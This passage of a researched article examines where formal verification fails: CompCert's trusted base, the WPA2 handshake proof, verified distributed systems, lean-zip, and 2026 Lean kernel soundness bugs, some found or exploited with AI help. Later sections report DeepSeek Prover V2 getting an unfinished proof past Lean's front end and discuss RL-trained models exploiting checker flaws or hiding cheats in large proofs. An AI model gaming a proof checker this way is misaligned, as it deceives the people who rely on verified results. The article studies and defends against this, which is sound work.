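The axiom was false for the OCaml code that users ran, but it was consistent, because a version of `get_helpers` that always reported failure would have satisfied it. Nobody could therefore have found the fault by looking for a contradiction in the logic. An axiom report would have listed the axiom, but a person would have had to compare it with the OCaml code. CompCert 2.5 replaced `get_helpers` with a function written and proved correct in Coq, which made the axiom unnecessary.

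### The trusted base

Leroy listed what people still had to trust despite his proof: the definitions of the languages, the unproved parts of the compiler, the tools that turned his Coq code into a running program, and Coq itself. He thought Coq was probably the least concern and the language definitions perhaps the most delicate. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines the trusted base in detail for the official releases and two research versions, including one for the KVX processor.

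| Part of the trusted base | What people have to trust | Faults that Monniaux and Boulmé report |
|---|---|---|
| Coq's kernel | It accepts only valid proofs | About one critical bug a year, none known to have affected CompCert |
| Extraction | It translates Coq code into OCaml correctly | None known to cause miscompilation |
| Calls to external code | OCaml functions behave as the proofs assume | None |
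| C semantics and front end | They agree with the C standard | An array of the wrong size; differences over a language extension |
| Assembly model | It agrees with the processor | A wrong result for some memory reads; incomplete lists of overwritten registers |
| Expansion and printing | Unproved OCaml code writes the right instructions | Wrong memory copies; "nand" printed as "and"; arguments in the wrong order |
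| Assembler and linker | Outside tools build the right executable file | None in the tools, which rejected some bad code from CompCert |

Monniaux and Boulmé thought it very unlikely that a kernel bug had let a false theorem about CompCert through by accident. The faulty proof would have to look innocent to readers, and the resulting error would have to be rare enough to escape testing. This argument depends on CompCert's developers being honest, so it is less reassuring about unreviewed AI-generated proofs. According to the CompCert project's release history, users have also been able to recheck the whole proof with Coq's separate checking program since February 2019, which gives them more protection than they had with Leroy's original version.

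Extraction has been used less than the kernel. Monniaux and Boulmé thought CompCert might be the only major project to rely on it, which leaves few other users to find its bugs.

Calls to external code carry a less obvious risk. An OCaml function, unlike a mathematical one, can return different results for the same input. Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of a function that returns the next value of a counter each time it is called. Coq can prove that two calls with the same input give equal results, yet the running program finds them unequal. They doubted that CompCert depended on such a repeated call anywhere, though they admitted that this was not obvious. In the official version of CompCert, they also found no axioms about what external functions do, although there had been at least one before `get_helpers` was removed.

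The array bug came from the front end misreading C. A program defined a global array `t` with three elements. Inside a function, it then defined a new `t` with four elements and, on the same line, an array `s` with the same size as `t`. Under the C standard, `t` already means the new array at that point, so `s` should have size 4. CompCert gave it size 3, which the developers later fixed. Gernot Heiser, lead designer of the verified operating-system kernel seL4, argued against relying on CompCert because nobody could be certain that its assumptions about C matched those in seL4's Isabelle proofs.

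### Errors in the model of the processor

The KVX processor has a *speculative load* instruction, which reads memory but returns 0 for an invalid address instead of stopping the program. The developers of the KVX version copied this rule from the documentation into their model. In CompCert's model, an address just past the end of a block of memory is invalid, but the real processor allows access to the whole page of memory around the block and returns whatever is stored there.

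All the proofs succeeded even though the rule was wrong. An optimisation could have relied on reading a 0 that the processor would not supply, and Coq would have accepted a proof that the optimisation was correct. The developers changed the model so that such a read returns an undefined value, which a proof cannot assume is 0.

Another fault concerned instructions in CompCert's assembly language that stand for short sequences of real ones. Those sequences sometimes overwrite registers that they use as scratch space, so the model has to list these registers. Monniaux and Boulmé report that the lists were incomplete for three types of processor. Apparently no wrong code resulted, because CompCert did not keep lasting data in the missing registers. If someone had added a common optimisation that leaves a function's return address in one of them, the proof would still have succeeded, but the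 compiled programs would have been wrong. An error in the model can therefore remain harmless for years, until someone changes the compiler in a way that relies on the incorrect part.

Most of the bugs were in the unproved OCaml code that expands these instructions and prints the final assembly text. In the worst case, an incorrect test of whether two registers were the same produced wrong memory copies on four types of processor, and the assembler and linker accepted the result. Someone found the mistake over "nand", a logical operation that gives the opposite result to "and", by compiling random programs. Monniaux and Boulmé blamed the bugs on ordinary causes, such as a lack of systematic tests and the need to keep two files consistent by hand. They saw a "chasm" between the questions that interest experts in proof assistants and the work that would make verified compilers more reliable.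 Their priority was to check the assembly model against real processors.

They also wrote that none of the problems they found were in the verified parts of CompCert. This fits the Csmith results, but the linking bug complicates the claim. The theorem did not cover that bug, but it was in an analysis used by verified passes.

### Moving code inside the proof

CompCert's developers have gradually extended the proof to parts of the compiler that people previously had to trust. Version 2.3 added a verified parser in 2014, and version 2.5 added a verified type checker a year later. In 2021, version 3.10 extended the proof to *bit fields*, which pack several small values into one memory word. By the current manual's estimate, about 90 per cent of the compiler's algorithms are proved. Users can buy a tool called Valex that checks the executable file produced by the assembler and linker.

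The manual still opens with the claim that "the executable code it produces is proved to behave exactly as specified". Taken literally, this overstates the proof, as VIPER's advertising did, because the theorem stops at a formal description of assembly code, before any executable exists. But the same chapter lists the stages outside the proof, which is much of what Cohn wanted from anyone who called a device "verified".

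Memory copies may be the next part to move. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the nuclear company Framatome uses CompCert for systems that shut down reactors. Framatome's programs copy many small blocks of data, which CompCert does inefficiently. It carries each copy through the proved passes as a single instruction, which the unproved OCaml code expands at the end.

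Berard and Kreckel wanted to make compiled programs faster, but optimising the unproved code that expands memory copies would have added to what people had to trust. They instead wrote a proved pass that expands the copies earlier, in a research version called Chamois-CompCert. Unproved code also looks for neighbouring copies to merge, and a verified checker confirms that each merge is correct. The work also takes the expansion of memory copies out of the trusted base, where Monniaux and Boulmé had reported the bug that affected four types of processor.

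## Verified software that failed outside its theorem

CompCert's developers once copied a wrong rule about a processor instruction into their model, and Coq accepted every proof that relied on it. Researchers made a similar mistake in 2005, when they proved a Wi-Fi design secure using a model that left out one step. The proof missed a flaw that affected almost every Wi-Fi device and went unreported for twelve years.

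### The WPA2 handshake

WPA2 is a security protocol that encrypts Wi-Fi traffic. When a phone or laptop (the *client*) joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, usually a router, in a *four-way handshake*. Both sides already share a secret, typically based on the Wi-Fi password. Each side sends the other a fresh random number, and both combine the two numbers with the secret to get the same new encryption key. After the third message, the client *installs* the key, meaning it starts encrypting with it. The fourth message confirms this to the access point.

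*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved the handshake secure, with a separate proof for each part of the protocol. It showed that the key stays secret even if an attacker tampers with messages or replays old ones. Other researchers had proved the encryption secure, provided that the client never used the same key and packet number twice. According to *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017), nobody found an attack for over a decade, apart from guessing the password.

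The condition about packet numbers matters because reusing a number with the same key can expose messages. The client uses the key and the packet number to generate a string of random-looking bits, called a *keystream*, and flips each bit of the message where the keystream has a 1. Suppose the client uses the keystream 0110 for two messages, 1011 and 0011. The encrypted versions, 1101 and 0101, differ only in the first bit, as do the original messages. An eavesdropper who can guess one message can therefore work out the other without the key. To avoid reusing a keystream, the client starts counting packets from zero when it installs a key and adds 1 for each packet.

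But messages sometimes get lost, so an access point that doesn't receive the fourth message sends the third one again. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that many clients responded by installing the same key a second time. This reset the packet number to zero, so the client reused its keystream. An attacker could cause the reset by blocking the fourth message, but radio interference could also cause it. Vanhoef had noticed the problem while rereading OpenBSD's Wi-Fi code for another paper, when he wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice.

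The 2005 theorem still holds, because the attacker never learns the key and cannot impersonate either side during the handshake. But the model did not include key installation, so the proof could not rule out installing the same key twice. The proof about encryption assumed that packet numbers never repeat under the same key, and nobody had proved that the handshake guaranteed this. Flyspeck's main theorem also had hypotheses that came from elsewhere, but its team had proved them.

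In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green thought that nobody had examined the two parts together because doing so is hard. He also blamed the IEEE, the standards body, for making its documents hard to obtain and never formally defining the handshake's states. One reader replied that combining the proofs would have been easy and that the IEEE would have found the flaw if it had required a proof before approving the protocol.

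The history of the repairs partly supports each of them. Vanhoef and Piessens argued informally that their first countermeasures would work, and the IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around both their own countermeasures and the IEEE's. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) then presented the first model detailed enough to show the attacks. It covered the handshake, the encryption and a power-saving mode that Vanhoef and Piessens had exploited. Three people built the model, so the task was feasible, but they had to include features that looked irrelevant to security.

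Cremers and colleagues used the automated prover Tamarin. Such tools traditionally treat encryption as unbreakable without the key. That assumption would have hidden the flaw, so the team let the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers. Without countermeasures, their model reproduced the known attacks. They then proved that the keys stay secret when some of the later countermeasures are in place. Reproducing the attacks first was a good test of the model, because a proof that a repair works means little if the model cannot show the original fault.

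Their proof covers the design, so it does not rule out mistakes in a particular device's code. For example, Android 6 had a worse version of the flaw, in which a repeated third message made the client install an all-zero key.

### Three verified distributed systems

A proof about running code can have similar gaps. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. In these systems, several servers hold copies of the same data and follow a protocol that keeps the copies consistent even if a server crashes. Such protocols are hard to implement correctly.

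The team read the code and documentation and ran the servers under bad conditions, with repeated network packets, interrupted disk writes and spurious errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 bugs in all:

| System | Specification | Verification tools | Shim layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
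| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| All three | 2 | 3 | 11 | 16 |

(At one point Fonseca and colleagues mention four bugs in the tools, but they describe only three.)

The *shim layer* is the code that connects the proved part of a system to the network, the disk and the operating system. Most of its bugs came from false assumptions about how these behave. Chapar's proof, for instance, assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by UDP, which can lose or repeat packets. Suppose one client stores "NA" and then replaces it with "Request". A second client reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another name. If the network then delivers the "NA" packet again, the server overwrites "Request" with "NA". A third client will then find "Reply" but not "Request", which Chapar's consistency guarantee was supposed to prevent.

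Verdi could lose data because it erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk. In a second bug, the program crashed when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. A function that Coq had generated from proved code called itself once for every log entry the server had missed, and each call used memory until it ran out. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

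The bugs in IronFleet's tools were more alarming because together they made the build program accept any program as verified, even one that asserted a falsehood. The developers had packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed whenever it started. The build program should have reported the crash, but it stopped reading the output after an earlier line that listed no errors. Neither fault was in the part of the tools that reasons about proofs. Fonseca and colleagues recommend giving the tools something false to make sure they reject it.

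The bug in IronFleet's specification was that it did not require servers to ignore repeated requests. If a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter and the network delivers the request twice, the server should add 1 only once. IronFleet's code did this correctly, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the protection, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that the property they had set out to prove did not include this protection, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues still counted it as a bug because applications generally expect the protection.

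The researchers searched for bugs for more than eight months, looking specifically for mistakes in the protocols as part of that work, and found no protocol bugs. By contrast, 12 of the 555 bugs they sampled from a year of reports on four widely used unverified systems were protocol bugs. They suggest that proved code is reliable because an error in it can survive only if the specification or the verifier has a matching error.

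They also warn against comparing the bug counts directly, since the unverified systems have far more features and users. Jones (2017), in a mailing-list reply headed *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that the proper comparison is with systems checked by other methods at the same cost. The study doesn't provide that comparison, so it cannot show that proof was the best use of the developers' time. It does help an auditor decide where to look, because the bugs clustered in interface code that typically ran to only a few hundred lines. Tests aimed at the specification, the tools and the shim layer could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

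### lean-zip

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, in Lean. According to a presentation by the Lean project (2026), the AI converted the library, passed its test suite and "proved the code correct". One of the main theorems about the new version, called lean-zip, said the following, with the names slightly shortened:

`data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024 → decompress (compress data level) = .ok data`

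If the data is smaller than a gigabyte, compressing it at any level and then decompressing the result returns the original data without an error. By June the project had replaced the fixed limit with one the user can choose.

Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, so that signs of a proof would not lead the AI agent running the tests to give up. The agent found two bugs. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, tried more than 105 million inputs, and wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib.

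One bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes of memory. It computed this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the result was 23 instead of 2⁶⁴ + 23. The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then allowed the program to write far more, overwriting whatever came next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header could trigger the bug.

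The other bug was in lean-zip's own code for opening ZIP archives, for which nobody had written any theorems. The code tried to reserve as much memory as a file's header specified without checking the size, so a tiny file could crash it if its header gave a size of several exabytes. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the size in the header with the real file.

Gopinathan thought the remarkable result was that the rest of the code had no memory errors, but concluded that a proof protects a program only if people have asked the right questions and the underlying software is trustworthy. The case reminded Regehr (2026) of his own experience fuzzing CompCert, where the bugs were also outside the proved part.

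Others thought the title unfair. After the user bumbledraven (2026) posted the article on the forum Hacker News, the commenter ctmnt pointed out that Gopinathan had found no error in the proved code, and that the fault was in the runtime, not in the kernel that checks proofs. Nobody had found data that changed after being compressed and decompressed, so the theorem was not in doubt. Gopinathan replied that users would still call a crashing program buggy, and that people who test a verified system are entitled to test all of it.

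The theorem is true, but "proved the code correct" suggests much more than it covers. As another commenter, akoboldfrying, pointed out, the theorem is about data compressed by lean-zip itself, but a real decompressor also receives files from elsewhere, some of them from attackers. The theorem would even hold for a program that left all data unchanged when compressing and decompressing. The test suite, not this theorem, gave evidence that lean-zip did what zlib does.

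The distinction between runtime and kernel is also less reassuring than ctmnt's comment suggests. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed that another bug outside the kernel could make Lean's editor display a false proof as checked.

### Copying CPython into Lean

AI systems are now producing such proofs in large numbers. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A proof about compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, but it still relies on a model of how the processor behaves. With so many proofs, people need an efficient way to check whether these processor models are accurate.

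Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, built such a check into their work from the start. CPython is the program that runs almost all Python code. Python has a reference manual but no precise written definition, so in practice CPython's behaviour defines the language. Andrews and Zhang had AI agents take each function through four steps:

1. An agent copies the function into Lean line by line, including its error messages and odd corners.
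2. The agent runs the copy and real Python on at least 50,000 tricky inputs. If the results ever differ, the copy is wrong.
3. The agent states something that should always be true of the function and proves it. If the statement turns out to be false, the agent proves that instead.
4. A second agent, which did not do the work, compares it with the original and tries to break it.

One of the copied functions counts the numbers in a Python `range`. For a range that counts up from `lo` and stops before `hi`, the formula is 1 + (hi − 1 − lo)/step, with any remainder dropped. Counting from 0 towards 10 in steps of 3 gives 1 + 9/3 = 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. The C code uses unsigned 64-bit numbers, which cannot be negative, so it represents a `lo` of −5 as 2⁶⁴ − 5. With `hi` equal to 5 and a step of 1, the subtraction gives 9 − 2⁶⁴, which wraps around to 9, so the count is correctly 10.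 The Lean copy reproduces this wrapping instead of using ordinary whole numbers, so a proof about the copy would expose any wrong count the wrapping caused.

By November 2026 the agents had written 613,318 lines of Lean in 1,539 files, including 18,898 theorems and lemmas. The reviewing agents had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16 per cent of CPython. Coverage ranged from 9 per cent of the standard library to all of the grammar rules.

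The work also produced 418 bug reports about Python itself. Andrews and Zhang describe most of the bugs as small, but about 55 can crash Python or corrupt its memory when someone runs ordinary Python code. These figures count reports, and Python's developers may not have confirmed them all. The reports still show an advantage of copying a program faithfully, because a model based on what the function was meant to do would have left the bugs out.

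In the first attempt, Andrews and Zhang asked the agents to copy every function and prove at least one thing about each. The agents did so, but a later review rejected more than half of the functions it covered. In one file, only 21 per cent passed. The proofs were valid but established almost nothing. For example, an agent might prove that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero. A function that always crashes also satisfies this, because it never returns anything.

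The reviewing agent now asks whether a broken version of the function could also pass. The statement "It always returns the right count" rules out versions that crash, return 0 for very large numbers or are off by one when counting down, while "If it returns, the answer is at least zero" allows all three. Fonseca and colleagues had used the same idea on IronFleet when they switched off its protection against repeated requests and found that the program still passed.

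This made the reviews much stricter. In the file that defines Python's types, the reviewer accepted none of the 142 functions at first and 135 after five rounds. The number of accepted functions sometimes fell. In `enum.py`, it rose to 35 out of 39, fell to 29 and ended at 37 after nine rounds. When a reviewer finds that an accepted proof is wrong about real Python, the project withdraws everything that depended on it.

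Such errors can survive the second step because testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. The agents therefore also test each accepted statement against real Python, which exposed several valid proofs that described Python incorrectly. In one case, the copy of Python's fast JSON encoder, which turns data into text, assumed that the computer would always supply as much memory as the encoder requested. Few computers could do that for the 16-terabyte string involved.

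One disagreement proves that a copy is wrong, but a copy can still be wrong after 50,000 agreements. If it is wrong for one input in a million, the agent would miss the error about 95 per cent of the time by testing that many random inputs. Choosing tricky inputs improves the odds if the agent guesses where the error is. A second agent may think of cases that the first one missed, but two agents based on the same AI model are likely to overlook some of the same cases.

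Testing a model against the real system also checks only the behaviour that the model includes. In a test of the 2005 handshake model against a real phone, every message might have matched, because the phone's packet number is not part of any handshake message. To find that flaw, someone had to notice that the phone did something the model left out. The CPython reviewers look for such omissions when they judge a proof, and the usual fix is to make the model more realistic, for example by letting a user's code raise an error halfway through a function.

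## False proofs accepted by proof checkers in 2026

When a model leaves something out, a proof can mislead people even though its theorem is true. A soundness bug is worse, because the theorem itself may be false. On 25 July 2026 the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean. The proof relied on a bug in each program and contained no valid argument against the conjecture.

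### The Collatz "disproof"

The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have worked on the conjecture for nearly a century, and extensive testing has never found an exception.

Kumar produced his proof with AI help, and it contained no `sorry`. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan, who also tested lean-zip, reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that has no proof. Gopinathan's version didn't need the conjecture, whereas a real disproof would have to establish something about the sequence of numbers. Since anything follows from `False`, the same method could have "proved" any other statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report, according to de Moura, and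 released it the same day.

The kernel was missing a check on certain definitions. Lean users can introduce a new kind of object with an *inductive type*, which lists the ways to build one. For instance, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. In a *nested* inductive type, an object can contain a collection of objects of the same type. A family tree, for example, consists of a person and a list of smaller family trees. The kernel translates a nested type into simpler types and checks those, but the translation could drop part of the original definition, which the kernel then never checked properly.

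Nanoda did check the part of Kumar's proof that Lean's kernel never inspected, but a week-old version accepted it because of a bug unrelated to Lean's. That version failed to check a name in expressions that pick one component out of a compound object. Jeremy Chen had reported the bug, and nanoda's current version no longer had it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

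A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author, Mario Carneiro, had ported that part of the code.

Ordinary source text could not have triggered the kernel bug, because Lean's *front end*, which translates what people type into the kernel's language, performs the check that the kernel was missing. Kumar's proof used *metaprogramming*, Lean code that generates other Lean code, to send a definition straight to the kernel. De Moura called suggestions to restrict metaprogramming misguided. A determined attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own.

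Lean's manual recommends comparator for any proof that may be malicious. When the fix for this bug came out, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned users that the bug worked even against comparator.

### Would anyone have noticed a less famous theorem?

By July 2026, AI systems had become good at finding counterexamples to conjectures, so a disproof of the Collatz conjecture was not absurd. Paulson made this point by asking "so why not Collatz?" before he explained what had gone wrong. The conjecture's fame mattered mainly because it drew experts to the proof, and nobody would have come to examine a false lemma deep inside a large library.

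Kumar also wanted people to examine the disproof. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, he used it to help launch his company, which uses Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that he co-wrote. Anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could see the cheat. The case is therefore weak evidence about how long a well-hidden cheat would go unnoticed.

The same article announces a $256 bet on that question between Max, a formal-methods researcher, and Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed AI-generated Lean proof passes comparator and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to find, even though at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss the proof. Either a kernel bug or a subtly wrong statement would count as a flaw.

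Max expects AI companies to train their models heavily on Lean because a proof checker gives a clear pass or fail, and he expects cheating because such training often produces models that cheat. Thomas also expects cheating but thinks experts will catch it quickly. A false proof that Lean accepts usually needs unusual commands, which people can search for, and people can examine the same definition in several ways. For example, writing out Kumar's bad definition as ordinary source text produces an error at once. Experts can also export a proof to a plain data file, which cannot run code, and inspect the file. Thomas worries more about volume, since an AI system could hide a small cheat in 100 million lines.

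Even if Thomas wins the bet, a false theorem that attracts little interest could survive much longer, because the bet covers only proofs that experts are already discussing. Automatic rechecking with up-to-date checkers would have protected obscure theorems too, since a current version of nanoda would have rejected Kumar's proof whatever its subject.

### True theorems with missing proofs

In 2025, an AI model had already got an unfinished proof of a true theorem past Lean's front end. The model was DeepSeek Prover V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to write Lean proofs. Its proof contained `apply?`, a command that searches for a useful lemma but doesn't prove anything by itself, so the front end should have reported the proof as unfinished. In the discussion *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025), Jason Rute pointed out that if Lean drops a theorem, the kernel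 reports no errors because it never receives the theorem.

The theorem was that if n non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n. This follows from the standard inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means, which the unfinished step was supposed to prove. But Thomas Zhu noticed that the step used whole-number division, in which 1/m is 0 whenever m is greater than 1. For two numbers, the step therefore claimed that their average is at least their product to the power 0, which is 1. This is false when both numbers are 0, because their average is 0. The theorem itself was correct, so reading it would not have made anyone suspect an error.

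GasStationManager worried about how companies train such models. The model gets a reward whenever the checker accepts a proof, so it will eventually find and use any flaw in the checker, even without any intention to deceive. Rute thought the model might have treated `apply?` as a legitimate step.

One proposed defence was to plant false theorems among the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the checker has a bug. However, if developers discard every model that gets such a proof accepted, they may be left with models that cheat only on other theorems. Rute also doubted that a model would try to prove a blatantly false theorem.

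Another idea was to have a second AI read the proof without using Lean. GasStationManager tried this with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both objected to the `apply?` line but missed the faulty division. The checkers had accepted a proof that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors, but both models rejected it because they couldn't follow its compressed commands. AI readers may be useful for finding suspicious passages, but their verdicts were too unreliable to replace a checker.

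### The bugs of 2026

Soundness bugs used to come to light slowly. Isabelle has had roughly one a decade, while the Rocq kernel has had about one critical bug a year. Early in 2026, people working with Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. Lean's turn came in the summer:

| Fixed | Fault | Who found it | What else caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Malicious code running alongside the kernel could trick it | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
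| 28 July | The kernel left part of a nested type unchecked | Ramana Kumar, with AI help | Current nanoda, but not lean4lean |
| By 1 August | Several other programming mistakes in the kernel | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with AI | Nanoda |
| 14 September | An answer depended on which questions the kernel had answered before | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda |
| 14 September | The kernel skipped a safeguard when it could not classify an expression | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Not nanoda; probably lean4lean |
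| 14 September | A counter overflowed and corrupted the kernel's memory | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime |
| 14 September | A text function's compiled code disagreed with its definition | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | The axiom report |

These bugs varied in seriousness. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that code able to exploit Hulin's bug already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The counter bug, like the one that affected lean-zip, was in Lean's runtime, and using it to prove `False` required a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

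The text function's bug was outside the kernel. When asked for a tiny piece of text from an extremely distant position, the function should have returned nothing, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used this mismatch to "prove" that an empty text was not empty, and then to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The axiom report showed that the proof relied on compiled code, which would have warned anyone who read it.

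The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) says that Selsam's three September bugs all needed deliberately constructed input to trigger them. They were therefore no danger to an honest author checking their own work. They matter for proofs from untrusted sources, and attackers may not have to find the bugs themselves. An OpenAI agent used a report of the bug involving earlier answers to build two different false proofs.

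Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, attributes the sudden rise in reports to AI models that had become very good at finding bugs (*Riemann con leche*, 2026), so the rise doesn't mean that kernels got worse in 2026. He says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked, only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. Max is less sure, and thinks some of OpenAI's bugs may have turned up when a model cheated during training, although the release notes attribute them to deliberate testing.

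### A smaller kernel or several kernels?

Paulson thinks Lean's kernel does too much. It has built-in rules for inductive types, including the nested ones behind the Collatz bug. He compares this to what Bertrand Russell called "theft over honest toil", meaning assuming what you want instead of deriving it.

In Isabelle and the HOL systems, the kernel has only a few basic rules, and developers derive the rest from them. To introduce the natural numbers, for example, they can prove that there is a smallest set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members. They then prove that induction and recursion work on this set. A mistake makes a proof fail but cannot add a false rule to the kernel. Paulson admits that the work is like "breaking rocks", and he isn't sure why systems like Lean can't build up recursion the same way.

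He is also unimpressed by independent checkers. He compares the proof terms they need to a spare car that you tow everywhere in case yours breaks down. Towing the spare causes the breakdown, and then the spare doesn't work either. He thinks people who care most about soundness should use HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle.

De Moura published his account of the Collatz bug two days after Paulson's article and reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that independent checking still works, because Kumar's proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. Nanoda had also caught all the other kernel mistakes that Selsam had found by then.

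These results weaken Paulson's remark that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. The independent checker nanoda rejected false proofs that exploited mistakes in the official kernel. But AI systems had built those proofs to look for bugs, and nobody had believed the theorems, so nanoda did not correct any result that mathematicians had accepted.

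De Moura's argument is also stronger for accidents than for deliberate cheating. Suppose each of two checkers accepts one bad proof in a thousand. If their failures are unrelated, both will accept only about one bad proof in a million. But someone who wants to deceive both can look for a bug in each and design a proof that exploits both, as in the Collatz case. The failures may also be related. Lean4lean inherited a bug from the code Carneiro ported, and nanoda shared one of the September bugs.

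A smaller kernel has less room for bugs, but that alone doesn't stop a checker from accepting a false proof. Adams got HOL Light to accept a false trigonometric formula by exploiting a loophole in its programming language, although its logic had no flaw. The smaller systems' low bug counts may also partly reflect how hard people have searched for bugs.

In August, Breitner brought part of Paulson's approach to Lean with a tool called lean-inductive-models. It rebuilds Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the rebuilt versions obey the usual rules. Both this tool and Nanoda catch the two false proofs that the OpenAI agent built.

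### Is Lean's logic consistent?

De Moura described the Collatz fault as a programming mistake and "not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". If the logic itself were inconsistent, any kernel that implemented its rules correctly would accept a proof of `False`.

Hales, who led Flyspeck, says he values mathematics for its consistency and "unparalleled reliability". His October 2026 article about Lean offers mathematicians some reassurance about Lean's logic. He cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate ordinary set theory into a logic like Lean's, and how to translate a version of that logic back into set theory with some extra axioms.

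The extra axioms assert the existence of *inaccessible cardinals*, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations of set theory. Later work by Carneiro helped establish that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory with infinitely many of these cardinals is consistent. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show the stronger result that Lean's logic and this extended set theory can prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

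The Collatz conjecture is a statement of this kind, so a valid Lean disproof of it would guarantee that a disproof also exists in the extended set theory. Kumar's proof gives no such guarantee, because the kernel accepted it in violation of Lean's rules.

Thomas still wants a complete written definition of Lean's logic, so that the rules are not just whatever the kernel accepts. He points out that nested types are still a subject of research. Breitner thinks people exaggerated the theoretical doubts about nested types. In his view, the theory was always plausible, and errors were more likely in the program's complicated bookkeeping.

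### A kernel with a proof of its own

Lean 4.35.0, released in October, added the command `lake check --paranoid`. It exports a proof and checks it with the official kernel and with nanoda, lean4lean and two new kernels, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, instead of risking a wrong answer.

Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent, under what de Moura describes as heavy supervision by Breitner. Breitner had first asked Claude for a checker that would justify each of its steps in a small system of set theory. That checker handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but constructing the justifications made it too slow for practical use. Con-leche doesn't need to justify each step, because its consistency proof covers every future run.

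The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory. The interpretation assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each object of the type. A proof of `False` is an object of type `False`, so the interpretation would have to assign it a member of the set for `False`, but that set is empty. So con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False` if the theorem is true and the program runs as written.

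Anyone who relies on this theorem still has to trust that the official kernel checked its proof correctly and that the set theory used for the interpretation is consistent. Some assumption about consistency is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

The theorem doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program. One concern is arithmetic on very large numbers. Lean now rejects older versions of GMP, a widely used library for such arithmetic, because their bugs could lead to unsound results. To guard against such faults, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking method.

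A bug in Lean's runtime is very unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so running both kernels protects well against such bugs. It protects much less against a mistake in the theorem about con-leche, because con-ron's guarantee depends on the same theorem. Nanoda and the official kernel are therefore still useful, even though nobody has proved them correct.

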